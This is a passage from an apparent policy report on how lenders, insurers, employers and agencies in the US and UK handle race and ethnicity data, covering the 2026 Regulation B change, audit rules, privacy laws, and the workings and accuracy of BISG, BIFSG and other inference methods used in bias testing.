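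Congress partly sided with the critics in 2018, when it overturned the Bureau's 2013 guidance warning car lenders that they could be liable for dealers' markups. Congress did not ban BISG, and many lenders continued to use it to test their own portfolios before an examiner did.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Most lenders estimated race because they could be liable for disparities they had not intended. Regulation B had provided for this disparate-impact liability, which it called the "effects test", since 1977. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to eliminate such liability as far as possible, and the CFPB then removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted its proposal unchanged.

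The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, refers to consequences when it forbids landlords and sellers to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, and the Bureau finds no reference to consequences in that law.

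Opponents point out that the Fair Housing Act's provision on home loans has no such phrase either, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau answers that this provision comes with an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race, which nobody would need if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. The exemptions in the credit law, such as permission to ask about marital status for certain purposes, excuse conduct that would otherwise be intentional discrimination, so they don't imply that the law covers disparate impact.

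The opponents' best evidence is a Senate report on the 1976 amendments to the credit law, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and cited the *Griggs* decision on employment tests as a guide. The Bureau accepts that the report supports them but considers it too weak to outweigh the Act's text. Opponents also argue that the Act's phrase "on the basis of" comes from *Griggs*, and that its rule on punitive damages, which takes account of how far a violation was intentional, implies that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replies that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, and that the damages rule may only distinguish degrees of intent.

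Earlier court decisions do not settle whether the Act covers disparate impact. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, but with little analysis of its text, and the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding the question. The Supreme Court will have to weigh a 50-year-old official reading against a text that, on its face, supports the Bureau better than it supports the opponents.

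The Bureau also argues, as the Office of Legal Counsel does about hiring, that liability for effects pushes lenders to make decisions based on race. Opponents responded that the Bureau gave no examples of lenders doing this, and that credit, unlike university places, is not in fixed supply, so one applicant's gain is not another's loss.

On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports that two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that sell statistical analysis or bias-testing software to lenders. They therefore have both expertise and a commercial interest in the effects test. The plaintiffs also argue that the Bureau analysed costs and benefits poorly, allowed too little time for comment and had no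 lawfully appointed head.

They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it applies to lenders now. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that Judge Beryl Howell set a schedule for written arguments that runs to 12 January 2027. The blog, run by a law firm, predicts that the lower courts will side with the plaintiffs on disparate impact and that the Supreme Court will be much less receptive. If the plaintiffs win on procedure alone, the rule will go back to the Bureau and the larger question will stay open.

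### What is left of lenders' reasons to estimate race

Suppose the invented lender makes car loans and approves them by district, which produces the 20-point gap between white and Black applicants. Before July 2026, a regulator who estimated race and found the gap could have required the lender to justify the district rule. Under the new rule, the lender breaks the Act only if it designed or applied the district rule intending to favour or disadvantage people by race. If the lender makes mortgages instead, the Fair Housing Act still covers the district rule's effect, and the gap can be measured from the lender's own records of race.

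The Bureau expects lenders to save money on creating, testing and auditing models for disparate impact, but it could not estimate how much. It expects the savings to be limited because federal housing law and state laws still apply. The National Consumer Law Center's analysis *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) notes that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law may still forbid credit decisions with a disparate impact. California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey also have strong credit discrimination laws, so a national car lender that stopped testing altogether would be taking a considerable risk.

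The CFPB's overhaul of Regulation B does not forbid lenders from using proxies to estimate the make-up of their applicant pools, but it does not confirm that they may. Several commenters who supported the rule asked for that confirmation. The CFPB declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws involved. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reads the rule as a signal that lenders may continue their proxy analysis, and advises them to do so. However, a lender that changes a policy after seeing its racial effects has less reassurance than before that it won't be accused of discrimination for making the change.

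Estimates of race also still have some value as evidence of intentional discrimination. Lenders' representatives asked the Bureau to declare that statistics alone can never prove it, but the Bureau left that question to the courts.

The ban on asking about race remains. NCLC points out that the rule did not change the section on what lenders may request. The rule also removed one of the few situations outside mortgage lending in which lenders could lawfully ask about race. Regulation B had let companies run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and ask applicants for the characteristic that made them eligible. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as a criterion in these programmes, so they no longer have that reason to ask.

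### Audit rules that reject, accept or prescribe estimates

States and cities have their own testing rules for hiring and insurance, and these rules differ on the use of inferred race. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions on hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no threshold that the tool must meet.

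New York City's rules require the auditor to use historical data from real use of the tool or, if there is too little, test data. Guidance from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, also bars auditors from using imputed or inferred demographic data, a prohibition the law itself does not contain. This prevents an auditor from choosing an estimation method that makes a client look good, and it spares applicants from having a race assigned to them. But it also limits the audit to people who gave their race. The summary must state how many applicants the auditor left out for lack of data. If records were as incomplete as those of pymetrics, the auditor could leave out more applicants than it tested.

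New York State's insurance regulator took the opposite approach in its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, which covers insurers that use AI or outside consumer data to decide whom to insure and what to charge. Xin and colleagues explain that the regulator encourages insurers to test numerically whether outcomes are worse for protected groups, but does not expect them to collect more data on those groups to do this. Insurers may use the data they hold or infer group membership by "accepted statistical methodologies". The letter prescribes no method, so two insurers with identical customers could choose different ones and reach different results.

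Colorado proposed to settle the method in advance. A 2021 state law, SB21-169, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance published a draft rule for life insurers that would make them test their decisions every year:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity with BIFSG, which adds first names to BISG.
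2. It runs a regression that compares approvals and premiums across the estimated groups, holding constant the type and size of the policy, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. If a gap is statistically significant and larger than a set threshold, it tests individual variables to find out which outside data contribute to the gap.

The industry objected that the draft was too rigid. In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers proposed an alternative that would allow other methods of inference and other control variables, and would also hold constant the output of the insurer's own model. That last change could alter the result. Suppose a model gives Black applicants worse scores on average, and the insurer sets premiums strictly by score. The Division's test could show that Black applicants pay more than white applicants of the same age and smoking status. The Council's test would show no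 gap, because applicants with the same score pay the same premium. It would detect discrimination by staff who depart from the model, but not discrimination built into the model.

Xin and colleagues still described the Division's test as a draft in 2026, so it is better evidence of what a regulator might require than of what insurers must do. With a fixed threshold, errors in the estimates could trigger an investigation of a fair insurer or clear an unfair one.

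| Rule | Recorded race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, most non-mortgage credit | Lenders may not ask, except in a self-test | Neither banned nor endorsed |
| Home Mortgage Disclosure Act | Lenders must ask | Required if an in-person applicant declines |
| Small-business lending rule, from 2028 | Larger lenders must ask | Not a substitute for asking |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The basis of the audit | Not accepted |
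| New York Circular Letter No. 7 | Insurers need not collect more | Accepted |
| Colorado's 2023 draft | Not the basis of the test | Required, using BIFSG |

### State privacy laws

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but about twenty states have passed consumer privacy laws since California did in 2018. Most resemble Virginia's, which treats data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin as sensitive and requires a company to get a person's consent before processing it. Virginia's law also treats citizenship and immigration status as sensitive, so it protects nationality more explicitly than the GDPR's Article 9 does. Oregon's adds national origin. California instead lets people tell a company to limit its use of sensitive data.

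Most of these laws exempt banks, or the financial data they handle, because a federal law already covers that data. Outside California, they also generally exclude data about job applicants and employees. Dating apps and online marketplaces have no such exemption. If Breeze operated in Virginia, it would generally need its users' consent to record their ethnicity.

Most state privacy laws do not say whether a guess about someone's ethnicity "reveals" it, so it is often unclear whether a company needs consent to make one. Colorado's privacy rules cover "sensitive data inferences", which are conclusions drawn from personal data to indicate characteristics such as racial or ethnic origin. A company may make them about people over 13 without consent only if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company deletes the data within 24 hours, does not share them and uses them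 for nothing else. A company that ran a quick internal test might be able to meet those conditions, but one that hired an outside auditor could not, because the auditor would have to receive the data. Colorado's insurance regulator has proposed requiring this kind of inference, which the state's privacy rules restrict elsewhere.

Few of the laws clearly permit companies to test themselves for bias. Laws of the Virginia type allow processing that a company needs to comply with other laws or to do internal research that improves its products, and a company could argue that an audit qualifies as either. Maryland's stricter 2024 law lets a company collect sensitive data only if the data is strictly necessary for a product or service that the person requested. The law exempts self-testing against discrimination from its ban on discriminatory uses of data, but does not clearly exempt it from the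 strict-necessity limit. A company that operates nationally can seek consent everywhere, rely on a different argument in each state, or test only where the law seems to allow it, as LinkedIn does by leaving members in some states out of its measurements.

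## How organisations come to infer what they do not collect

Laws that stop an organisation from recording race rarely require it to estimate race instead. Organisations usually make such estimates because they have a reason to test their decisions and already hold names and addresses, from which they can estimate race statistically without asking anyone a new question.

### From a missing field to an estimate

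The clearest case is American car lending, where lenders could not ask borrowers their race. The CFPB therefore estimated it with BISG, as *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains. BISG combines names and addresses, which every loan file already held, with census data. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, regulators also expected lenders to test their own lending with proxy data.

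The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), also came to use inferred data, but for different reasons. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu et al., 2023) examines how federal agencies responded to President Biden's January 2021 order to check their programmes for racial disparities. The IRS collects only the personal characteristics that the tax code allows, which exclude race, ethnicity and sex. The Census Bureau has race data, but confidentiality laws limit what the two agencies can share, and even a single research project needs a lengthy legal review. Treasury officials also feared that a compulsory question about race would make people less willing to comply with tax law. The Treasury began estimating race in 2021.

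Estimation also involves less paperwork. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, a federal agency must usually seek public comment and get approval from the White House budget office before adding a question to a form. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to publish a notice before linking its records to another agency's. According to Gupta and colleagues, estimating race from data already on file requires neither step. Laws meant to limit what the government knows about people have thus made the least direct method the easiest to adopt, even though its results are biased in ways that are hard to check without self-reported data.

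### Mortgages, car loans and hiring

If legal limits on collecting race data lead researchers to infer race, they should infer it more often in markets where lenders may not ask about it than in markets where lenders must ask. American lending fits this prediction. Researchers can study mortgages using the race that applicants reported, but they have to estimate race when they study car loans.

The economist Jonathan Lanning used BISG to infer the race and ethnicity of car buyers because lending law had kept race out of their loan applications. He used CFPB data on millions of loans that dealers arranged between 2008 and 2013, and summarised the results in the Chicago Fed's *Evidence of Racial Discrimination in the $1.4 Trillion Auto Loan Market* (2023). Dealers added an average of 0.21 percentage points more to the interest rates of Black borrowers than to those of white borrowers, and 0.18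 points more for Hispanic borrowers. White borrowers most often paid no markup, while Black borrowers most often paid the maximum, typically two points, which adds nearly $1,400 to the cost of a typical loan. Black and white customers paid almost identical prices for the same vehicles, so weaker bargaining is an unlikely explanation. Nobody can check these findings against what the borrowers would have said about their own race or ethnicity.

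For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or on the rules for demographic data. Those in American finance reported that their institutions inferred race with BISG, following the CFPB's example. Those in hiring often had data in the race and gender categories that US employers report to the government, and they objected to inference; one said they "would be deeply opposed to doing that in this context".

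This evidence does not come from a controlled experiment. Only four of the 38 participants worked in finance, and the researchers found many participants through their own contacts and LinkedIn searches. Car loans also differ from mortgages in ways unrelated to the ban, such as the dealer's role in setting the rate. But the ban plainly explains why the car loan files do not record race.

If Congress lifted the ban but did not require car lenders to ask, many would probably go on estimating. One participant in the interviews said that federal law let the finance industry collect demographic data through optional surveys, but that very few people responded. The participant's institution used the few answers to check its inferred data. Mortgage data is much fuller because mortgage lenders must ask.

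### The UK recruitment audits

British recruitment fits the causal claim less well, because UK law lets organisations ask applicants their ethnicity to monitor equality. Employers also have good reason to test recruitment tools for discrimination, since they are liable if a tool discriminates even when another company built it, as barristers point out in Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*. Yet several suppliers of these tools estimated applicants' ethnicity without asking them.

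From August 2023 to May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates, with the companies' agreement. Auditors read the companies' policies and design documents and interviewed their staff. The audits did not cover generative AI or biometric tools such as emotion detection in video interviews. The ICO published the results in November 2024 as *AI tools in recruitment*. The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part.

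Most of the providers had considered bias, and many used the four-fifths rule as a minimum standard, so they needed to know which groups candidates belonged to. Several predicted gender and ethnicity, often from a name and sometimes from the rest of a profile or application, and added the result to the candidate's record. The ICO regards deliberate inferences of this kind as special category data. Some providers did not treat them that way and had not identified the extra condition the law requires. They also did not always tell candidates clearly what they were doing, and candidates could not see the inferred information. One company, which scored written answers to interview questions, inferred candidates' characteristics from their names to monitor bias. Its privacy policy and the recruiters' policies each referred candidates to the other.

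Another company had built a large database of potential candidates from job networking sites and data vendors. It too inferred gender and ethnicity from names and profiles, but it let recruiters use the results to filter people in or out of a list of suggestions. It relied on an outside organisation for its bias tests, which used only artificial data. The ICO considered the filter unlikely to be fair or to have a lawful basis. The case supports the argument for the GDPR's ban, because customers can select people by ethnicity once a supplier creates a field for it.

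The ICO gave several reasons for finding the estimates inadequate even for honest monitoring:

- Providers could estimate only gender, ethnicity and age, so they could not test for bias on the other characteristics that the Equality Act protects, such as disability.
- They could estimate ethnicity accurately only in large categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian". Smaller groups were too difficult to identify reliably, and there would probably be too few people in them to measure.
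- They generally could not show that the estimates were accurate enough to reveal bias, and very few had properly assessed the risk that a test would miss it.

The ICO concluded from this that inferred data will not be accurate enough for bias monitoring and so will not comply with data protection law. The evidence does not support so broad a conclusion. The auditors found that providers had not demonstrated accuracy, but their findings on bias contain no error rates, and a provider that had checked its estimates against self-reported data would have a better case. Small groups are also a problem for surveys, because asking people directly puts them in the right category but does not increase the number of Bangladeshi applicants for a job.

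The ICO advised providers to ask candidates directly, through an optional survey after the recruitment process. Rejected candidates may be less willing to answer by then. One provider that the ICO praised avoided much of this problem by sending its survey straight after a game-based assessment. It attached the answers to anonymous profiles and used the profiles of people who did not answer as an additional test set.

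The ICO also considered the ethnicity data that employers already collect from new staff for equality monitoring. It thought reusing this data would be more accurate than inference but would probably breach the rule on purpose limitation. The data would also not be enough, because an employer that knows only that it hired ten Asian candidates cannot tell whether it accepted 20% of 50 applicants or 5% of 200.

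When it announced the audit results, the ICO (2024) said it had told the providers to collect accurate information from candidates and had confirmed that they carried out its recommendations. It then spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. According to the report's chapter *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, most of their recruitment tools ended with an optional demographic question, and employers used the answers to monitor bias, not to choose candidates. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the report can't establish that the earlier audits changed the industry. But it does show that asking candidates was practical, and that the earlier providers had not been forced to infer demographics.

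### Refusals, cost and fear of the results

Sapia.ai, one of the audited companies, makes a chat-based interview tool. It stated in *ICO Recommendations for AI Tools in Recruitment* that until late 2023 it inferred special category data from names to fill gaps where candidates had not provided it.

Some American officials filled the same gaps by judging people's race by sight. The Department of Agriculture must report the race and ethnicity of people who receive food stamps, so that it can detect discrimination. If applicants did not state their race, staff recorded what they thought it was. The department ended this practice in the food stamp programme only in the early 2020s. Gupta and colleagues found that staff in some of its county offices had also classified farmers by sight, despite a 2011 departmental rule against it. No law stopped food stamp officials from asking applicants their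 race, but they guessed because they had to report it and some applicants had not answered.

People's reluctance may depend on who is asking. When a social media company in Andrus and colleagues' study asked users whether they would share more demographic information to make its search results more diverse, they generally refused, and wondered what the company would then hide from them. In the *Demographic Data Survey Full Report*, a survey for the UK government, most respondents were comfortable giving such data to a third party that helped check whether systems were fair. People often say they would share data and then ignore the form, so the survey probably overstates how many would answer. Even so, an independent body might get more answers than a platform that people already distrust.

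Organisations also infer demographics because asking users for them is disruptive and can be hard to justify commercially. One consultant in the interviews gave the example of a company that wants to test for gender bias but has no data on gender. It would have to interrupt all of its users, perhaps millions, to ask, and the consultant questioned whether any company would. Some fairness teams had to justify new data by its likely effect on commercial targets, and gave up when they could not. Asking about race would mean the same interruption, which a company can avoid by estimating race from names already on file. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), by LinkedIn researchers, attributes the shortage of race data to "platform choices, legal constraints, and cultural norms".

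Fear of the results is a good explanation for not testing, but a weaker one for inferring demographics. Several participants in Andrus and colleagues' study worried that uncovering discrimination without a plan to correct it would expose their company to lawsuits. A gap measured with estimated race could be just as embarrassing in court. The American privilege for self-tests does not cover estimates, so a lender worried only about litigation would have some reason to ask applicants their race, or not to test at all.

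An outside auditor may infer race even when the organisation has it on record, because the organisation will not share it. But this requires access to names or addresses. Many of the consultants and software vendors interviewed never saw their clients' personal data, so they had nothing to infer from. Some tested their clients' systems on public datasets from similar fields. One drew up a causal model with the client's staff and used it to show how discrimination might arise, without examining any data about people.

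### When nobody tests

Outside hiring, healthcare and a few financial services, few of the practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed had direct access to data on race, and most did not try to test their products for racial bias. Those who tried generally used proxies or inferred values, but seldom put these methods into regular use. A product manager at a social media company recalled colleagues asking "Where's race?" about every assessment.

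European privacy law influenced these decisions even though 80% of the participants worked in the United States. Companies that operated in Europe usually had data on gender and age, which Article 9 does not cover, but not on race, which it does. Some also saw risks in inferring race, because the law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and the company might have to show them its guesses. Legal limits can therefore discourage companies from both asking about race and estimating it, and a company with no duty to test can avoid the risks by doing neither.

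Organisations may not test for discrimination, even where it is clearly banned, if regulators do not expect them to. A participant from finance said that rules forbid discrimination based on sexuality, but that regulators do not enforce them because they know the data is hard to obtain. Names and addresses can be used to estimate race but are little help in estimating sexuality.

President Biden ordered federal agencies to look for disparities, yet most had no way to do it. Gupta and colleagues read all 25 available plans that agencies filed in response. Twenty-one listed the lack of demographic data as an obstacle. Eight agencies committed to changing their forms, four proposed to link records and two planned surveys, but only one was using estimates. Thirteen had at best a partial or vague plan. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the main reason many agencies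 had for trying.

Caution accounted for some of this inaction. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier survey of federal agencies in which 47 of 79 respondents named laws against data sharing as a barrier to linking records, but 66 named regulations and policies that made it difficult. Agencies tend to be cautious when the law is unclear, so a limit on data can stop tests that it does not forbid.

Employers that collect the data do not always test for bias either. Most of the tools in the ICO's later study asked candidates about their background, but many employers had not fully assessed whether their processes were fair or considered whether the outcomes were biased, according to *Key findings*, another part of *Recruitment rewired*. Only a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. In March 2026, the ICO said in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards*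 (2026) that it expects employers that use automated decisions in recruitment to test regularly for biased results, and suggested that they consider monthly reviews.

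## How race and ethnicity are inferred from names, addresses and other data

BISG is the standard American method for estimating race from names and addresses. It was used in the Ally case, and health researchers and political scientists also use it widely. It needs only two sets of published census figures and some multiplication. Most newer methods either add information to it, such as first names, or replace the census figures with a model trained on other data.

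### What the census supplies

BISG starts from a table of surnames. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists the 156,621 surnames that at least 100 people reported, and gives the share of people with each surname in each racial or ethnic group. About 90% of the population has a listed surname.

Some surnames are much better clues to race and ethnicity than others. The Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) reports that 91% of people named Garcia are Hispanic, and that the ten most common Hispanic surnames cover 14.2% of Hispanic people. The ten most common surnames among white people cover only 4.4% of them. "Smith" is a weak clue because 73% of Smiths in the 2000 census were white, only slightly more than the white share of the whole population. Surnames do little to distinguish Black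 from white Americans, who share many of them, partly because many formerly enslaved people had English surnames.

The other census figures are the Bureau's counts of how many residents of each small area belong to each group. Dividing an area's Black population by the country's Black population gives the share of Black Americans who live there. According to *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022), most of the gain from using addresses comes from knowing a person's zip code, though smaller areas give the best results.

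To match people to these figures, the CFPB removed suffixes such as "Jr" from surnames. For a name like Smith-Jones, it used Smith, and tried Jones only if Smith was not listed. It then placed each address in a census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, or in a zip code if the address was less precise. It dropped people whose surnames were not listed, and expected this to exclude about a tenth of its records.

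### The formula and a worked case

BISG combines the two clues with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The surname gives a starting probability for each group, and the address then raises or lowers it:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s is a surname, g is an area, and the vertical bar means "given". P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group who live in the area. Dividing the product of these shares by its sum over all groups makes a person's probabilities total one.

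Suppose a country has only two groups, Black and white, and 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black. Two in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents live in her area, as does one in every 200,000 of its white residents.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share of the group living in the area | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |
| Product of the two | 0.000008 | 0.000003 |
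| Product divided by the total, 0.000011 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Judging by her surname alone, she was probably white, but with her address included, she is probably Black. This can happen even if the area is not mostly Black. If the country has 40 million Black and 200 million white people, the area has 800 Black and 1,000 white residents. The address changes the estimate because the area is 44% Black, compared with 17% for the country.

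### Where the assumptions fail

The formula is correct only if surname and address are independent within each group, so that, for example, Black people with a given surname are spread across the country in the same way as other Black people. The surname Lee shows how this can fail. Many white, Black and Asian Americans are named Lee, and the Asian Americans among them are mostly of Chinese or Korean descent, so they are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in a Chinese or Korean neighbourhood. BISG uses the share of all Asian Americans who live there, including those of Indian and Filipino descent, so it underestimates the chance that a Lee in that neighbourhood is Asian. The assumption also fails when relatives live near each other.

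*A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) relaxes the assumption by adding voter-roll data on which surnames occur in which places, and finds that ordinary BISG was consistently less accurate, in relative terms, for small groups. The violation may be modest, however. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) finds that differences between counties in Florida and North Carolina explained at most 0.61% of the variation in names within each group beyond what chance would produce.

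An auditor also has to assume that the people in the records resemble the people in the census. Suppose 200 Black and 800 white residents of the area in the worked example apply for car loans. The applicants are 20% Black, but the formula uses the 44% share among all residents, so it will overestimate the number of Black applicants. Lenders made this objection to the CFPB. According to NADA, the car dealers' association, the industry's 2014 study found that the Bureau's method overestimated the number of African Americans by 41%. The dealers had a commercial interest in discrediting the method, but the objection is sound in principle, since people who apply for credit can differ from their neighbours in income and age.

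### First names and unlisted surnames

BIFSG, which Ioan Voicu proposed in 2018, adds a third clue, the share of each group that has a given first name, P(f | r):

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ the same product summed over all groups

Suppose the applicant's first name is four times as common among white people as among Black people. Only the ratio of the two products matters, so her Black product can stay at 0.000008 while her white product rises from 0.000003 to 0.000012. Her probability of being Black then falls from 0.73 to 0.40. First names are especially useful for telling Black and white Americans apart because the two groups share so many surnames. Until April 2026, the Census Bureau had not published a table of first names since 1990 and had never published one by race, so researchers had to build their own from sources such as voter rolls. The new table covers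 53,615 names.

BIFSG assumes that first names, surnames and addresses are all independent within a group, which is less plausible than BISG's assumption. For example, an Asian American with a Korean surname is far more likely to have a Korean first name than a Vietnamese one.

Neither formula can use a name that is missing from the tables. Most software then uses the area alone, so everyone with an unlisted surname in the same neighbourhood gets the same estimate. About a tenth of the population has an unlisted surname, and this group is not representative of the whole. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, studied two million voters in Florida and North Carolina, which record voters' self-reported race. Hispanic voters were about 31% of those with unlisted surnames and 10% of the rest.

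Their remedy uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model assigns to text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A second model learns which embeddings go with which groups, and can estimate the race of someone whose name was not in its training data. They trained the most accurate version on the full names and self-reported race of two million voters in four other southern states. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in the estimated Hispanic share of a neighbourhood from 12.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and the error in the Black share from 10.0 to 5.3. Across all voters the gains were much smaller, because most people's surnames are listed.

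### Keeping the probability or choosing a label

BISG estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. Many auditors treat the most likely group as the person's race, which can give a different count from adding up the probabilities. If 100 applicants each have a 0.73 probability of being Black, the first method counts 100 Black applicants and the second counts 73. If each has a 0.35 probability of being Black and a higher probability of belonging to another group, the first method counts none and the second counts 35.

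In a mostly white population the second kind of error is more common, so labelling tends to undercount minorities. When Chasalow and colleagues tested this on Florida voters, assigning each voter to their most likely group overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

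Some auditors assign a person a race only if its estimated probability passes a threshold such as 80%. The applicant in the worked case would then be left unlabelled, and the audit would cover only people who have distinctive names or live in segregated neighbourhoods. These people may not be typical of their group.

Averaging the probabilities works if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 73% of people with a 0.73 probability of being Black are Black. For Black voters, Chasalow and colleagues found an average calibration error of about 0.02 or less in Florida and 0.03 in North Carolina. Calibration was worse for Asian and Hispanic voters. In the CFPB's test on mortgage applicants, adding up the probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%, according to the consultancy Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026).

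LinkedIn's systems never assign a member to a single group (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). A member with a 0.73 probability of being Black counts as 0.73 of a person in the Black average, with the remaining 0.27 spread across the other groups. Labels are still needed for decisions about individuals, as when the government decided which Ally borrowers to pay.

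### What a single accuracy figure hides

The political scientists Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber tested BISG on Florida voters in 2024. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a rival model, reports that the overall error rate was 15.1%. In a mostly white population, a method can have a low overall error rate while doing badly on everyone else.

Xin and colleagues used BIFSG with zip codes to label 1.85 million North Carolina voters with their most likely racial or ethnic group, then linked the labels to car insurance prices. The labels were right for 81% of voters, but labelling every voter white would have been right for 67%.

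An auditor needs to know a method's precision and recall for each group. Precision is the share of people given a group's label who belong to that group, and recall is the share of the group's members that the method correctly identifies. The table gives both, calculated from Xin and colleagues' counts.

| Self-reported group | Voters | People with this label who belong to the group | Members of the group who get this label |
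|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 86.1% | 91.0% |
| Black | 433,825 | 73.9% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| Other | 54,639 | 20.0% | 13.4% |

About three quarters of the voters the method labels Black are Black, but it misses more than a third of Black voters and labels 140,072 Black voters white. It finds most Hispanic voters but also labels many others Hispanic. The "other" category, which includes Native Americans, is close to useless.

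Precision also depends on the racial makeup of the pool. Suppose a method correctly labels 80% of Black people and wrongly labels 5% of white people as Black. Among 1,000 applicants of each race, it labels 800 Black and 50 white applicants as Black, so 94% of the people it labels Black are Black. Among 100 Black and 1,900 white applicants, it labels 80 Black and 95 white applicants as Black, so only 46% are. A small employer may therefore learn very little from an accuracy figure based on a national sample.

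Argyle and Barber found that BISG is most likely to mislabel members of minorities as white if they live in wealthy, educated and politically active neighbourhoods. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, found the same pattern among Black voters in North Carolina. BISG mislabelled about 40% of them in the poorest areas and more than 65% in the richest. Dasanaike and Imai attribute much of the pattern to unlisted surnames, because it weakened among voters with such surnames when the researchers used full names to predict race. That can't be the main explanation for Black voters, because most of them have listed surnames. The address is a more likely one, since BISG gives a Black family a higher probability of being white if it moves to a mostly white suburb.

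Inference methods are usually tested on voter rolls, which are large and in some states record race, but leave out people who cannot vote, including non-citizens. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) instead used the self-reported race of Uber users who agreed to share it for research. This is closer to what a company would face, although people who consent may differ from those who don't. Osoba and colleagues cite the Uber study for the finding that BISG's accuracy also varies with age. One probable reason is that the surname table combines all generations, while younger Americans are more diverse than older ones.

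### Names alone, photographs and other records

Some programs classify people by name alone. Dasanaike describes two well-known ones, Ethnicolr and NamePrism. Ethnicolr was trained on the sequences of letters in Florida voters' names, and its labels are right about 75% of the time when each group counts equally. NamePrism was trained on 74 million names from email and social media data and sorts people into 39 "nationality" groups, which describe where a name comes from, not citizenship.

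Race and ethnicity can also be inferred from photographs. In a 2025 study of American local officials, Lee and Velez combined names with software that classifies faces. Their method classified 88.8% of officials correctly, compared with 84.5% for BISG. People can also do the labelling, as American food stamp officials did when they judged applicants by sight. Both approaches estimate how someone looks to others, which may differ from how they describe themselves. This is an advantage in some audits, because a landlord who turns away a dark-skinned tenant at the door is reacting to her appearance, whatever she would tick on a form. However, the software is trained on labels that people assigned, and it reproduces their mistakes.

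Researchers have also tried to infer race from what people write. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, said that existing labelled datasets were small, inaccurate or missing some of the four most common racial and ethnic groups. They instead trained a model on the accounts of users who described their own race or ethnicity. This yields far more examples, though people who mention their ethnicity online probably write about it more than others do.

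Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested how much extra data fields improve estimates of race. In the setting they studied, their results weaken the concern that an organisation with enough ordinary records could work out anyone's race. They also found that adding fields can affect accuracy differently for majority and minority groups, so an auditor cannot assume that more data will help the people the audit is meant to protect.

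### Language models

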